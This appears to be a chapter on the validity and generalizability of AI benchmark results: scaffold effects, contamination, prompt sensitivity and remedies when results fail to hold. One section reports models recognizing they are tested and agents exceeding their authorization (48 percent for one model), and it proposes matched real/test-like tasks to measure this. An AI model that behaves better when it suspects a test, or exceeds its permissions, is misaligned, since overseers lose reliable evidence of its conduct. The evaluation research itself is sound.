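Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when a result is *projectible*, meaning that we are justified in extending it to unobserved cases. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a high score on a legal benchmark fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions when the relevant text is supplied". The two descriptions predict different results on a request that requires finding current law, but the same results on every test item, so more items of the same kind can't show which is right.

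Evaluators often try to cross such gaps by combining studies. Reynolds recommends recording each study's object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Two studies form a chain only if the first ends where the second begins in all five respects, or if further evidence covers the difference.

Suppose that in one study a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and in another, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for cases itself. Neither study shows that the memos are correct after the lawyers review them. The application could omit a decisive case from one memo in five, and checking for invented citations would not reveal the omission.

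Two studies can also match in all five respects and still give a wrong answer when combined. In an invented example, one study shows that defective drafts become rarer as benchmark scores rise, and the other shows that reviewers catch 90 percent of the defects in those drafts.

| | Defective drafts per 100 | Caught in review | Left in final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (higher benchmark score) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
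| System B (lower benchmark score) | 40 | 39 | 1 |

Reviewers caught 45 of the 50 defects, so the 90 percent is accurate. Applying it to each system predicts one remaining defect for A and four for B, when the reverse is true. A's defects might be omissions, which are hard to notice, and B's might be obvious inventions. To combine the studies, the evaluator needs the catch rate for each system, not the average:

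chance of a final defect, given the score = chance of a draft defect, given the score × chance that review misses it, given the score

This kind of link was missing when some vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content on the grounds that the tools retrieve text from authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

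A law firm can avoid the chain by checking the finished memos produced for its own requests. In Reynolds's invented data, review cuts the number of defective memos about termination clauses from 38 in 200 to 1, but only from 52 to 18 for memos about notice periods. The firm would have good evidence for using the application for termination clauses and good reason not to use it for notice periods. It would not learn whether the benchmark predicts such results, because it tested only one application, with one benchmark score.

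Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's approach already requires evidence for these links. The added record-keeping is most useful when one company runs the benchmark, another builds the product and a third studies its use, because none of them sees the whole chain.

### What a few tasks can show

In 1989–90, California ran a voluntary science assessment in which students rotated through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water and tested lake water to discover why fish were dying. Three raters scored every response from 0 to 4. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), gives the variance components:

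| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.298 |
| Tasks | 0.092 |
| Raters | 0.003 |
| Student × task | 0.493 |
| Student × rater | 0.000 |
| Task × rater | 0.002 |
| Residual | 0.148 |

The student × task interaction is larger than the student component, so the ranking of students changed considerably from task to task. With one task and one rater, the coefficient for ranking students in science is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.32. Unlimited raters would raise it only to 0.38. With five tasks, the coefficient is 0.70 with one rater and 0.73 with three. Reaching 0.80 with one rater takes nine tasks, or more than two hours of testing per student.

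Agreement between raters hides this problem. The same components imply a correlation of (0.298 + 0.493) / 0.939 = 0.84 between two raters who score one task. The correlation is high because both raters score the same performance, which includes any advantage the student has on that task alone. A school that reported only this correlation could mistake a reliable test of classifying leaves for a reliable science test.

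The 0.493 may also include chance variation from day to day, because each student did each task only once. Brennan cites later studies in which students' relative standing on a single task changed a lot between occasions, while their average over tasks was fairly stable. Using more tasks reduces the error whether it comes from the task or the day, but a low mark at the rock station isn't good evidence that a student has a lasting weakness with rocks.

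A test designer could shrink the interaction by making all the tasks slight variations of one another. This would raise the coefficient, but the claim would cover a narrower range of tasks. Brennan advises against raising reliability this way, and asks designers to show that their tasks reasonably represent those they might have used.

AI agents also differ in which tasks suit them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks in areas including web browsing, programming and customer service. If an evaluator wants to rank models on varied agent tasks, taking all the tasks from one benchmark gives a projected coefficient of about 0.44, while spreading the same number of tasks over all nine gives 0.75.

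They also tested extrapolation directly on four benchmarks left out of the analysis. Their statistical estimates of each model's general performance agreed with the rankings on those benchmarks better than simple averages did (mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.46). Each comparison included between 6 and 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### New versions of old problems

A benchmark that has been public for years may overstate what a model can do, because the model may have seen the answers in training. To address this, GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates so that evaluators could change the names and numbers. Unlike paraphrasing, changing the numbers can change the correct answer, so that a memorized answer would be wrong. GSM-Symbolic reported that models lost accuracy when only the numbers changed.

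Such a fall has at least two possible causes. The model may have memorized the original answers, or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Harder problems should lower the scores of all systems, whereas memorization should hurt only systems that saw the originals. An evaluator can therefore include a system whose training ended before the benchmark was published:

| | Original problems | New versions | Fall |
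|---|---|---|---|
| Trained after publication | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Trained before publication | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

In these invented figures, the older system's drop suggests that the new versions are about 4 points harder. The other 8 points of the newer system's drop are consistent with memorization but don't prove it, because the same added difficulty can affect a strong and a weak system differently. Researchers can check difficulty further by asking people to solve both versions, or by generating new numbers of the same size as the old ones.

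The best-documented case is ImageNet, whose test set Recht and colleagues rebuilt in 2019 by following the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but the drop was smaller for newer and better models. If researchers had fitted their models to the original test over years of competition, the newer models should have dropped at least as much. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the new and old images. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that evidence useful but still regard fitting to the test as a concern. That seems right, since newer models could have been both better fitted to the old test and better at coping with new images.

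The order of the models stayed the same. Later alternatives to ImageNet, including LAIONet (2025) and ImageNot (2026), also produced large drops in scores but stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore consider ImageNet much better evidence of how models rank at classifying images than of any particular error rate. However, these comparisons included models of very different quality, and the order of models with similar scores could still change.

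As with reworded questions, a stable average can hide changes in individual items. Reynolds reports 32 comparisons from a 2026 dataset in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark problems. The average score changed by a median of 0.7 percentage points, but the average change per item had a median of 6.8 points, because gains on some items canceled losses on others. Some of the change per item may be due to chance. Stability also doesn't make a system safe, since a dangerous error that occurs in both versions counts as no change.

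### The software around an agent

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues calculated separate reliability coefficients for two objects of measurement: model-scaffold combinations and models alone. Across the nine benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for the combinations but only from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models. A leaderboard can therefore rank finished products reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them.

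Adding tasks would help little. Even unlimited tasks would raise each benchmark's coefficient for models by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. The remaining error arises because some models suit certain scaffolds better than others. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the expected agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.15, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58.

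Four other papers give examples of how much one model's score can change. The figures come, in order, from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 45.9% with a standardized scaffold | 55.4% with Claude Code |
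| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.1% with one scaffold | 57.8% with another |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next, banking conduct rules | 82.1% when it must search for the policy | 93.6% with a reviewer added |
| GPT-4o, 15 customer service tasks | 40.0% with a "ReAct" loop | 66.7% with direct tool calls |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the customer service study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3 percent on one run and 86.7 percent when rerun with nothing changed, a difference half as large as the largest scaffold effect. In the banking study, Qwen was the most compliant of four models with the reviewer and the least compliant with the search tool. But the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, and the interaction between model and scaffold was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

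Other differences come from poor connections between the scaffold and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. As with a faulty parser, an evaluator should repair the connection before drawing conclusions about the model. In the paper's own tests, no scaffold led consistently, and the direction of a scaffold's effect changed with the model.

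The estimated interaction between a model and a scaffold also depends on which other models are in the study. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher with the Goose scaffold than its average and Goose's average would predict. Leaving another model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduced that advantage to 1.9 points.

Computing limits are also part of the setting. In the Terminal-Bench comparison, the lower-scoring scaffold used 256.9 million input tokens (the units of text a model reads), while the other used 3.9 million. A cap on tokens would probably widen the gap in scores. An evaluator who reports a score without its token, time and cost limits leaves out conditions that a buyer may be unable to match.

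An agent's environment can also change while its scaffold stays the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on the 14 models and more than 500 runs mentioned earlier, and the researchers have since extended the study. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistance and customer service. They ran every task five times, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, renamed and reformatted the data that tools returned, and paraphrased the instructions.

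Rabanser and colleagues found that most models did nearly as well with failing tools and altered formats as without them, but paraphrased instructions lowered some models' scores considerably. The first result may partly reflect how mild the changes were, and the researchers say they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. They also used one scaffold per benchmark, so the study can't show whether another scaffold would give the same pattern. They recommend benchmarks that generate new conditions on demand, for example by renaming database fields, instead of using a fixed set of tasks.

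Many agents solved a task on one run and failed it on another, even when nothing had changed. The study measures consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets only 0.36, and one that always fails gets 1. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. That score combines consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success.

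### Questionnaire answers and behavior

Even invariant questionnaire scores would not show how a chatbot behaves, so researchers have compared scores with behavior directly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas.

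The questionnaires seemed to work when compared with one another. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as theory predicts for people. But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a job applicant.

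Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. The behavioral measures are also limited, since each trait is tested with one task. Counting stereotyped words in letters may capture only part of what a sexism questionnaire covers.

Another possible explanation is that questions written for people don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. The answers formed scales for five traits, each with a coefficient alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

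The average correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so unreliability doesn't explain the low average. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most consistently. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

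Contreras found that questionnaire scores for how well a model adapts to the user correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several scales. If the difference holds up, an evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges would wrongly conclude that it predicts behavior people would recognize.

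### Agreement about good teaching

*Knowledge without Wisdom* shows the same danger in a practical task. Sixteen language models rated transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. The researchers compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with *value-added* scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than similar students elsewhere.

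The models' ratings were closer to one another than to the observers' ratings. Ratings that matched the observers' more closely did not match student learning more closely, and on several scales the models tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students learned less. Counting only cases where three models gave the same rating often made this worse. The ratings therefore generalized fairly well across models but did not extrapolate to student learning.

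Ratings that correlate with expert opinion may not correlate with learning, even when expert opinion does. For example, if ratings correlate at 0.5 with expert opinion, and expert opinion correlates at 0.5 with learning, the correlation between ratings and learning can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

The researchers also analyzed the squared gap between each model's standardized rating and the value-added score. The choice of model accounted for about 7 percent of the variance in that error, the choice of prompt for 2 percent, and their interaction for another 2 percent. Much larger shares came from differences in how models rated particular transcripts, so changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to reliably reduce the error.

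Value-added scores are noisy, and each covers a year of teaching, while a transcript covers part of one lesson. Such noise normally pulls correlations towards zero, so it can explain weak correlations more easily than consistently negative ones. The lessons came from four school districts, and some of the models are old, so the result may not hold for current models or other subjects.

### Test and use as two conditions

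Evaluators usually want a safety score to describe how a system behaves in use, but they measure it in a test. We can treat the setting as a facet with two conditions, *test* and *use*. A benchmark holds this facet fixed at *test*. If a system breaks rules less often when a situation looks like a test, its score will be too favorable, and adding more tests will not correct it.

Developers look for signs that a model recognizes a test, sometimes by having a second model search its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for reasoning about how a response will be graded or rewarded. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, which can reveal recognition that is absent from the written reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, internal signs that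 the model was considering whether it was in a test appeared in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Clear statements of this in its written reasoning appeared mainly in extreme or obviously artificial scenarios.

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most when the test gives a very good result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) objects that one such situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the instances. It adds that a more capable model might recognize tests more often while mentioning them less.

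Reasoning about grades doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have behaved worse. But the improvement from 48 percent to zero could reflect both better behavior and better recognition of tests, and the two figures can't separate them. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Sample size also matters, because a model that never fails in 100 independent cases could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, which would mean many failures in millions of uses.

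Evaluators can make tests more like actual use by taking inputs from real conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some of them drawn from actual use. To measure how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, evaluators need matched pairs of cases that differ only in how much they look like a test, because realistic inputs alone don't show this.

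Suppose an evaluator collects 400 real tasks in which an agent could exceed its permissions. For each one, the evaluator makes a second version with typical signs of a test, such as an invented company name and a conveniently placed password file. The agent exceeds its permissions only in the real version of 15 tasks, only in the test-like version of 3, and in both versions of 1. Its violation rate is therefore 4 percent on the real versions and 1 percent on the test-like ones. The standard error of the 3-point difference is √(18 − 12²/400) / 400, or about 1.05 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. Testing only the test-like versions would have underestimated the violation rate on the real tasks by three-quarters.

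Even this comparison has limits. A conveniently placed password file changes how tempting it is to break the rule as well as how realistic the scenario is, so people should check that both versions offer the same opportunity to break it. If the agent breaks the rule equally often in both, it may have recognized both as tests, or neither. Checking its reasoning and internal activity helps, but both methods can miss signs that it recognized a test. Past conversations also come from users of an earlier system, and people may ask for different things from a more capable one.

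The hospital group could get closer to actual use by running its assistant silently on live messages. Pharmacists would answer patients as usual, and the group would later mark the assistant's answers to the same messages. This would test the assistant on patients' real spelling, medicines and questions. It couldn't show what patients would have asked next or whether they would have followed the assistant's advice, because they would never have seen its answers.

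## What to do when results do not hold

Suppose that in the silent run, the hospital's assistant correctly answers 91 percent of messages with no misspellings but only 78 percent of those with a misspelled drug name. The group's claim covered both kinds, so an invariance law has failed. The 13-point gap is too large for a medicines service to accept as error.

Kane gives investigators two options when results do not hold. They can keep the claim and change the measurement procedure so that its scores come closer to the universe score. Or they can narrow the universe, for example to correctly spelled messages, and make a narrower claim.

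### Repairing a faulty step

Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations when a prediction about a test fails: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study didn't test the prediction properly. Checking the study first makes sense because faults in its procedure are often easy to fix. For example, when Hua and colleagues replaced rigid answer matching with a language-model judge, much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts disappeared. Averaging over many templates would have taken more work than fixing the scoring.

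A repair can also make scores agree without making them right. For example, a judge that marks every answer correct gives 100 percent under every template. A repair has failed if scores agree better across conditions but no better with a trusted standard. Hua and colleagues therefore compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts and found that they largely matched. Cronbach and Meehl treat a rescored test as a new test that needs validation on fresh data.

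They also advise investigators who find a specific fault to redo the study and report nothing in the meantime. That advice is risky for AI evaluators, who may look for faults only when they dislike a result. Publishing the scores from before and after the repair lets readers see how much the repair changed the results.

### Sampling more conditions

If the procedure is sound and the scores still change, the evaluator can add more conditions and average over them. This avoids narrowing the claim, but the new conditions have to belong to the facet across which the scores changed. Anand calls running more items the field's reflexive response to noise, and says it is futile when judges disagree about which systems are better.

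For the hospital, sampling means testing with the same share of misspelled messages as patients send. If 30 percent of messages contain a misspelled drug name, the assistant's accuracy over all messages is 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 78 = 87.1 percent.

Averaging over more conditions, such as judges or prompts, mostly takes more model calls and more marking, and the benefit varies. Messing compared language-model judges with people's votes on 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. When a single judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, its preferences matched 67.0 percent of the votes, excluding ties. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised this to 72.5 percent. When the judges chose directly between the two answers, the same averaging raised agreement only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent.

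Sampling is the wrong choice if the average hides a difference that users need to know about. The hospital's average of 87.1 percent is correct across all messages, but a patient who misspells a drug name has a 22 percent chance of a wrong answer. The group should report the results with and without misspelled drug names, as well as the average.

### Standardizing on one condition

An easier response is to standardize the prompt, so that everyone uses the same one, while still making a claim about all prompts. Results from different evaluators then agree more closely, but they may all be wrong.

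For example, in the invented benchmark from the discussion of D studies, the variance components were 0.40 for systems and 0.20 for the system × prompt interaction, and the remaining error with 100 questions was 0.03. If each evaluator picks one prompt at random, the interaction is random error, because a prompt that helps a system in one evaluation will usually be absent from the next. Reliability and validity are then both 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.03) = 0.635.

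Now suppose all the evaluators adopt the same prompt. Any system that suits this prompt gets the same advantage every time, so the 0.20 becomes part of what repeats:

reliability = (0.40 + 0.20) / 0.63 = 0.952

The advantage still has nothing to do with the other prompts that the claim covers. On average over the prompts the evaluators might have chosen, validity stays where it was:

validity for all prompts = 0.40 / 0.63 = 0.635

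The validity equals the reliability multiplied by 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667, the share of the repeatable variance that reflects performance over all prompts. This gives 0.952 × 0.667 = 0.635. Even if more questions bring the reliability close to 1, the validity can't exceed 0.667.

Standardizing on one prompt has turned a random error into a *systematic* one, meaning an error that is the same in every repetition. Averaging tends to cancel the errors of evaluators who each pick their own prompt, but it can't remove an error they all share. The interaction gives the difference between two systems a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.20), or 0.63 points. Two systems that are equally good over all prompts could therefore easily appear half a point apart in every study that uses the same prompt.

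Standardizing can also lower validity if the evaluators previously averaged over several prompts. Suppose each evaluator used to draw ten prompts and ask ten questions with each. The error variance was 0.20 / 10 + 3.00 / 100 = 0.05, so reliability and validity were both 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889.

| Procedure, with 100 answers per system | Reliability | Validity for all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator draws one prompt | 0.635 | 0.635 |
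| Each evaluator draws ten prompts | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| All evaluators use the same prompt | 0.952 | 0.635 |

An evaluator who chose a procedure by its reliability would replace ten prompts with one, which would lower validity from 0.889 to 0.635. This is how Kane explains the *reliability-validity paradox*, in which a change that makes a test more reliable can make it less valid.

Standardization works well when a condition raises or lowers all systems' scores equally, because the effect then cancels in a comparison. A change in the ranking under a second condition suggests that standardization was the wrong choice. Evaluators who always use the standard prompt can't detect such a change, so they should occasionally test another prompt.

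A fixed procedure is also easier to exploit. In a case Messing discusses, 27 private variants of Llama 4 took part in Chatbot Arena before launch, and only the top scorer's result appeared. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard deviations above the average. For a model with 3,464 votes, Messing projected a gain of 10 points on the Elo scale, which Chatbot Arena borrows from chess. The projected gain rose to 41 points if one language-model judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, and was 7 points with three judges and five prompts. A 41-point lead corresponds to winning about 56 percent of votes against an equally good model. Collecting more votes reduces the part of the gain due to the sample of voters and matches, but not the part due to a fixed judge and prompt.

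### Narrowing the claim

The evaluators who share one prompt could instead limit their claim to performance with that prompt. The advantage that prompt gives some systems then counts as part of their universe scores, and the validity of this narrower claim is 0.952. The evaluators can use the same data and need no further calls.

Kane describes a trade-off in which a narrower universe makes a score more valid but reduces its *import*, meaning how much follows from the score. A system's average over all prompts supports a prediction about a prompt that nobody has tried. Its average with one prompt is a weaker basis for that prediction, since in the invented benchmark the correlation between systems' long-run scores on two prompts is only 0.667. An evaluator who keeps narrowing the universe ends up claiming only that one system gave one answer on one run. That claim is almost certainly true,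 but nothing about future use follows from it.

Narrowing also increases the number of scores to report. If results differ across five prompts, three judges and two languages, and the evaluator reports each combination separately, every system gets 30 scores. A buyer who uses a sixth prompt still has no score for it, and a developer can advertise the best of the 30.

*Redefining the object* is one form of narrowing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) proposes that "the judge" should mean a model together with its prompt. It gave two judges ten questions under two evaluation prompts with equivalent meanings, with 20 trials each. The answer preferred in most trials changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because a judge that is almost evenly split can easily favor a different answer in another set of 20 trials. The new definition is accurate, but it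 means that evidence of a judge's agreement with human experts applies only to the prompt used in that comparison, so anyone who edits the prompt has to check again.

An evaluator can limit the number of scores by summarizing the variation instead of listing every condition. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests three summaries of accuracy across paraphrases:

- *strict accuracy*, the share of questions a model gets right in every paraphrase;
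- *expected accuracy*, the average over paraphrases;
- *any-paraphrase accuracy*, the share it gets right in at least one.

The earlier model got 60 of 100 questions right in all ten wordings, 20 right in half of them and 20 wrong in all. It scores 60 percent if a question must be right in every wording, 70 percent on average across wordings, and 80 percent if one right wording is enough. The hospital would care most about the 60 percent, because a patient who asks once may use any wording. The 80 percent matters to a programmer who can run each answer and rephrase the request if it fails.

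The strict and any-paraphrase figures depend on how many wordings the evaluator used, so they mean little without that number. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of answering each wording of every question correctly, its strict accuracy is 59 percent with five wordings and 35 percent with ten.

Narrowing is the right choice if users will meet only the conditions that remain. Sometimes the evaluator can ensure this. For example, the hospital could have patients pick their medicine from a list, so that misspelled names no longer reach the assistant. The 91 percent would then be a reasonable estimate for actual use, though patients who used to misspell names may also ask harder questions. If the hospital keeps the free-text box and its website still says "91 percent accurate", people are applying the score to conditions it doesn't cover.

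### Converting to a reference condition

Engineers faced a failed invariance law when they found that the length of a steel rod depends on its temperature. They don't need to average over many temperatures or give the rod a separate length for each. They can measure it at any ordinary temperature and convert the result to a reference temperature of 20 °C:

length at 20 °C = measured length / (1 + 0.000012 × (temperature − 20))

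A steel rod that measures 1,000.24 mm at 40 °C is therefore 1,000.00 mm long at 20 °C. Once someone has established a *correcting law* like this, keeping the broad claim takes almost no extra work. The law can also handle an interaction between temperature and material. Aluminum expands about twice as much as steel, so the engineer looks up a different coefficient for it. This works because the material is easy to identify and predicts how the object will respond.

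Like NIST's mixed models, item response models apply the same idea to questions of different difficulty. In the simplest model, the logit of a system's chance of success is the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. A system that answers 73 percent of questions with a difficulty of 0 has an ability of 1, so the model predicts that it will answer 50 percent of questions with a difficulty of 1. This correction for difficulty assumes that a question is equally difficult for all systems of the same ability, so questions with DIF can make it misleading.

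*Many-facet Rasch measurement* extends this model by adding a severity parameter for each judge. If one judge is half a logit too strict, the analyst can adjust for that. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends the method for detecting and correcting the effects of individual prompts or models, but warns that it can fit poorly when language models give almost the same rating every time. A severity adjustment also can't remove a judge's preference for a particular system.

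To address its simulated judges' bias toward long responses, the tutorial suggests controlling for length in later analyses, calibrating the scores on a sample with human ratings, or telling the judge to ignore length. Researchers must repeat the earlier checks after applying any of these remedies. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would work on these data because the simulation added a simple length effect, but a real judge might reward length up to a point and then penalize it.

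Researchers have found no counterpart to the rod's material for prompts, so they can't inspect a model and predict which wording will suit it. Sampling temperature is at least a number, but Messing notes that its effects on the variability of outputs are neither linear nor additive, so no fixed adjustment per unit would work. An untested correction formula can do harm, because the converted scores may look comparable when they aren't. Researchers can check for this by measuring a few systems under both conditions and comparing the converted scores with the measured ones.

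### AlienBench

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten language models to describe creatures from other planets. Each model wrote 30 descriptions under each of six prompts, including a plain baseline and prompts that asked for a planet with no light or with strong gravity. Three judge models then examined ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry and how it moves, and counted those that differ in kind from Earth animals. Moving by rolling counts as a difference, but having six legs does not.

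The researchers then rewrote the baseline prompt in five ways and collected ten descriptions per model with each new wording. They decided in advance to call two wordings stable if the models' rankings correlated at 0.9 or more and their scores differed by no more than one point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs met both criteria. The rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Qwen3.8 came third with one wording and ninth with another.

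Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen note that chance may have contributed, because ten descriptions is a small sample. An analysis of variance on their published averages gives variance components of 1.92 for models, 0.80 for wordings, and 0.55 for interaction and chance together. If the descriptions vary as much under the new wordings as under the baseline, about half of the 0.55 is chance, and the remaining 0.28 or so reflects models responding differently to the wording. With unlimited descriptions, the correlation between two wordings would then be about 1.92 / (1.92 + 0.28) = 0.87, above 0.75 but still below the target.

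The same averages allow a test of the simplest correcting law, a constant shift. One rewording began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", and it raised the average score from 4.10 to 6.48. Subtracting 2.38 from every model's score reduces the average gap from the baseline score from 2.38 points to 0.65. Some models remain far off:

| Model | Baseline score | Score with the new wording | Converted score |
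|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.10 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.18 | 6.83 | 4.45 |

The two models were almost equal under the baseline, but their converted scores are 2.7 points apart. They are the most extreme of the ten, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. With another rewording, which began "Envision a creature found on an alien world", the average was 0.24 points above the baseline, and a constant shift reduced the typical gap only from 0.67 to 0.65. The shift removes the change common to all models but leaves the interaction between model and wording.

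Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen chose to standardize and to narrow the claim. They tell future users to keep the exact wording and not to compare scores from different wordings, and they limit the benchmark to relative comparisons under its "fixed configuration". They also present the average over six prompts as an answer to the sensitivity they found. The six prompts are different versions of the task, each in a single wording. If the effects of wording are unrelated across versions, averaging reduces their variance to a sixth, but they reworded only the baseline, so they can't tell from their data whether the effects are unrelated.

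We can still say that Ministral 3 14B had the highest average of the ten models, 6.55, with these six prompts, ten features and three judges. Ministral also came first or second under all six wordings of the baseline, which gives some support for a broader claim. The order of the models in the middle has no such support. The paper warns against using the scores as a measure of general creative ability.

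The fixed configuration may also not last, because an evaluator needs the same versions of the three judges to add a new model, and the providers may withdraw those versions.

### Narrowing after the fact

One objection to letting investigators narrow the universe is that they can keep removing conditions until every test passes. This would be easy in AlienBench, where only one pair of prompts was stable. The baseline prompt contains "a creature that lives on an alien planet", and the rewording that correlated with it at 0.97 contains "a creature that lives on another planet". None of the other four prompts contains the words "a creature that lives on". An evaluator could restrict the universe to prompts with this phrase, give a plausible reason, and report almost perfect agreement.

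Kane replies that finding out how far a law applies is a legitimate part of science. Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but only up to a certain stretch. Physicists found this limit by testing springs, and nobody accuses them of trimming the law to fit. An evaluator who discovers that a ranking holds in English but not in Telugu has likewise learned something about how far the ranking applies.

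That seems right, but Kane's reply doesn't distinguish a real limit from a lucky selection. The limit of Hooke's law appeared again in new springs, but the phrase "a creature that lives on" came from a search through 15 pairs of prompts. The highest of 15 correlations is probably high partly by chance.

Cronbach and Meehl therefore require an investigator who adds conditions to a generalization to collect fresh data, normally before publication. If the new data agree with the revised theory, the investigator no longer has to fear that it was "gerrymandered" to fit the first sample. For AlienBench, a test could use ten new prompts containing the phrase. If ten models each wrote ten descriptions per prompt, the test would produce 1,000 descriptions and 3,000 verdicts.

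Another safeguard is to justify an exclusion with a reason that doesn't depend on the result. Messing excluded the multiple-choice prompt that didn't ask for a letter because it broke a general rule about keeping the answer format constant. Someone could have given that reason without seeing any scores. Messing also published how the result changes if that prompt is included, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can use the other figure. A reason alone is weaker protection than fresh data, since people can usually think of one after seeing the result.

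A narrower claim can hold on fresh data and still not be useful. A result might hold in every new test for prompts containing one particular phrase, even though nobody cares about those prompts. An evaluator can report how much of the intended use the narrower claim still covers. If the hospital excludes misspelled drug names from its claim without changing the text box, its 91 percent figure applies to only 70 percent of messages.

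The evaluator may also have to conclude that the score isn't ready for use. Cronbach and Meehl describe the choice between changing the test and changing the theory as a gamble with the investigator's own effort, and they don't ask the test's users to share that gamble. If a sound study of a published test gives essentially negative results, they want the report to serve as a "stop sign" until someone reconciles the test with its interpretation or abandons the test. Until then, people can use the test to find ideas to check against other evidence, but nobody should base a final decision on it.

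### Choosing a response

An evaluator can first repeat the test to rule out chance and check the software and instructions for faults. If the result still does not hold, what to do next depends mainly on whether users will encounter the conditions that caused the failure.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost | Claim that remains | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the procedure | A parser, judge or prompt is faulty. | Finding the fault and validating the new version | The original claim | Scores agree better with one another but no better with a trusted standard. |
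| Sample more conditions | Users will meet many conditions, and an average is useful to them. | More calls, marking and test material | The original claim, with less error | The average hides a group with much worse results. |
| Standardize | The condition affects all systems about equally, and only comparisons matter. | Systematic error that repetition can't reveal | The original claim, with a possible bias | A second condition changes the ranking. |
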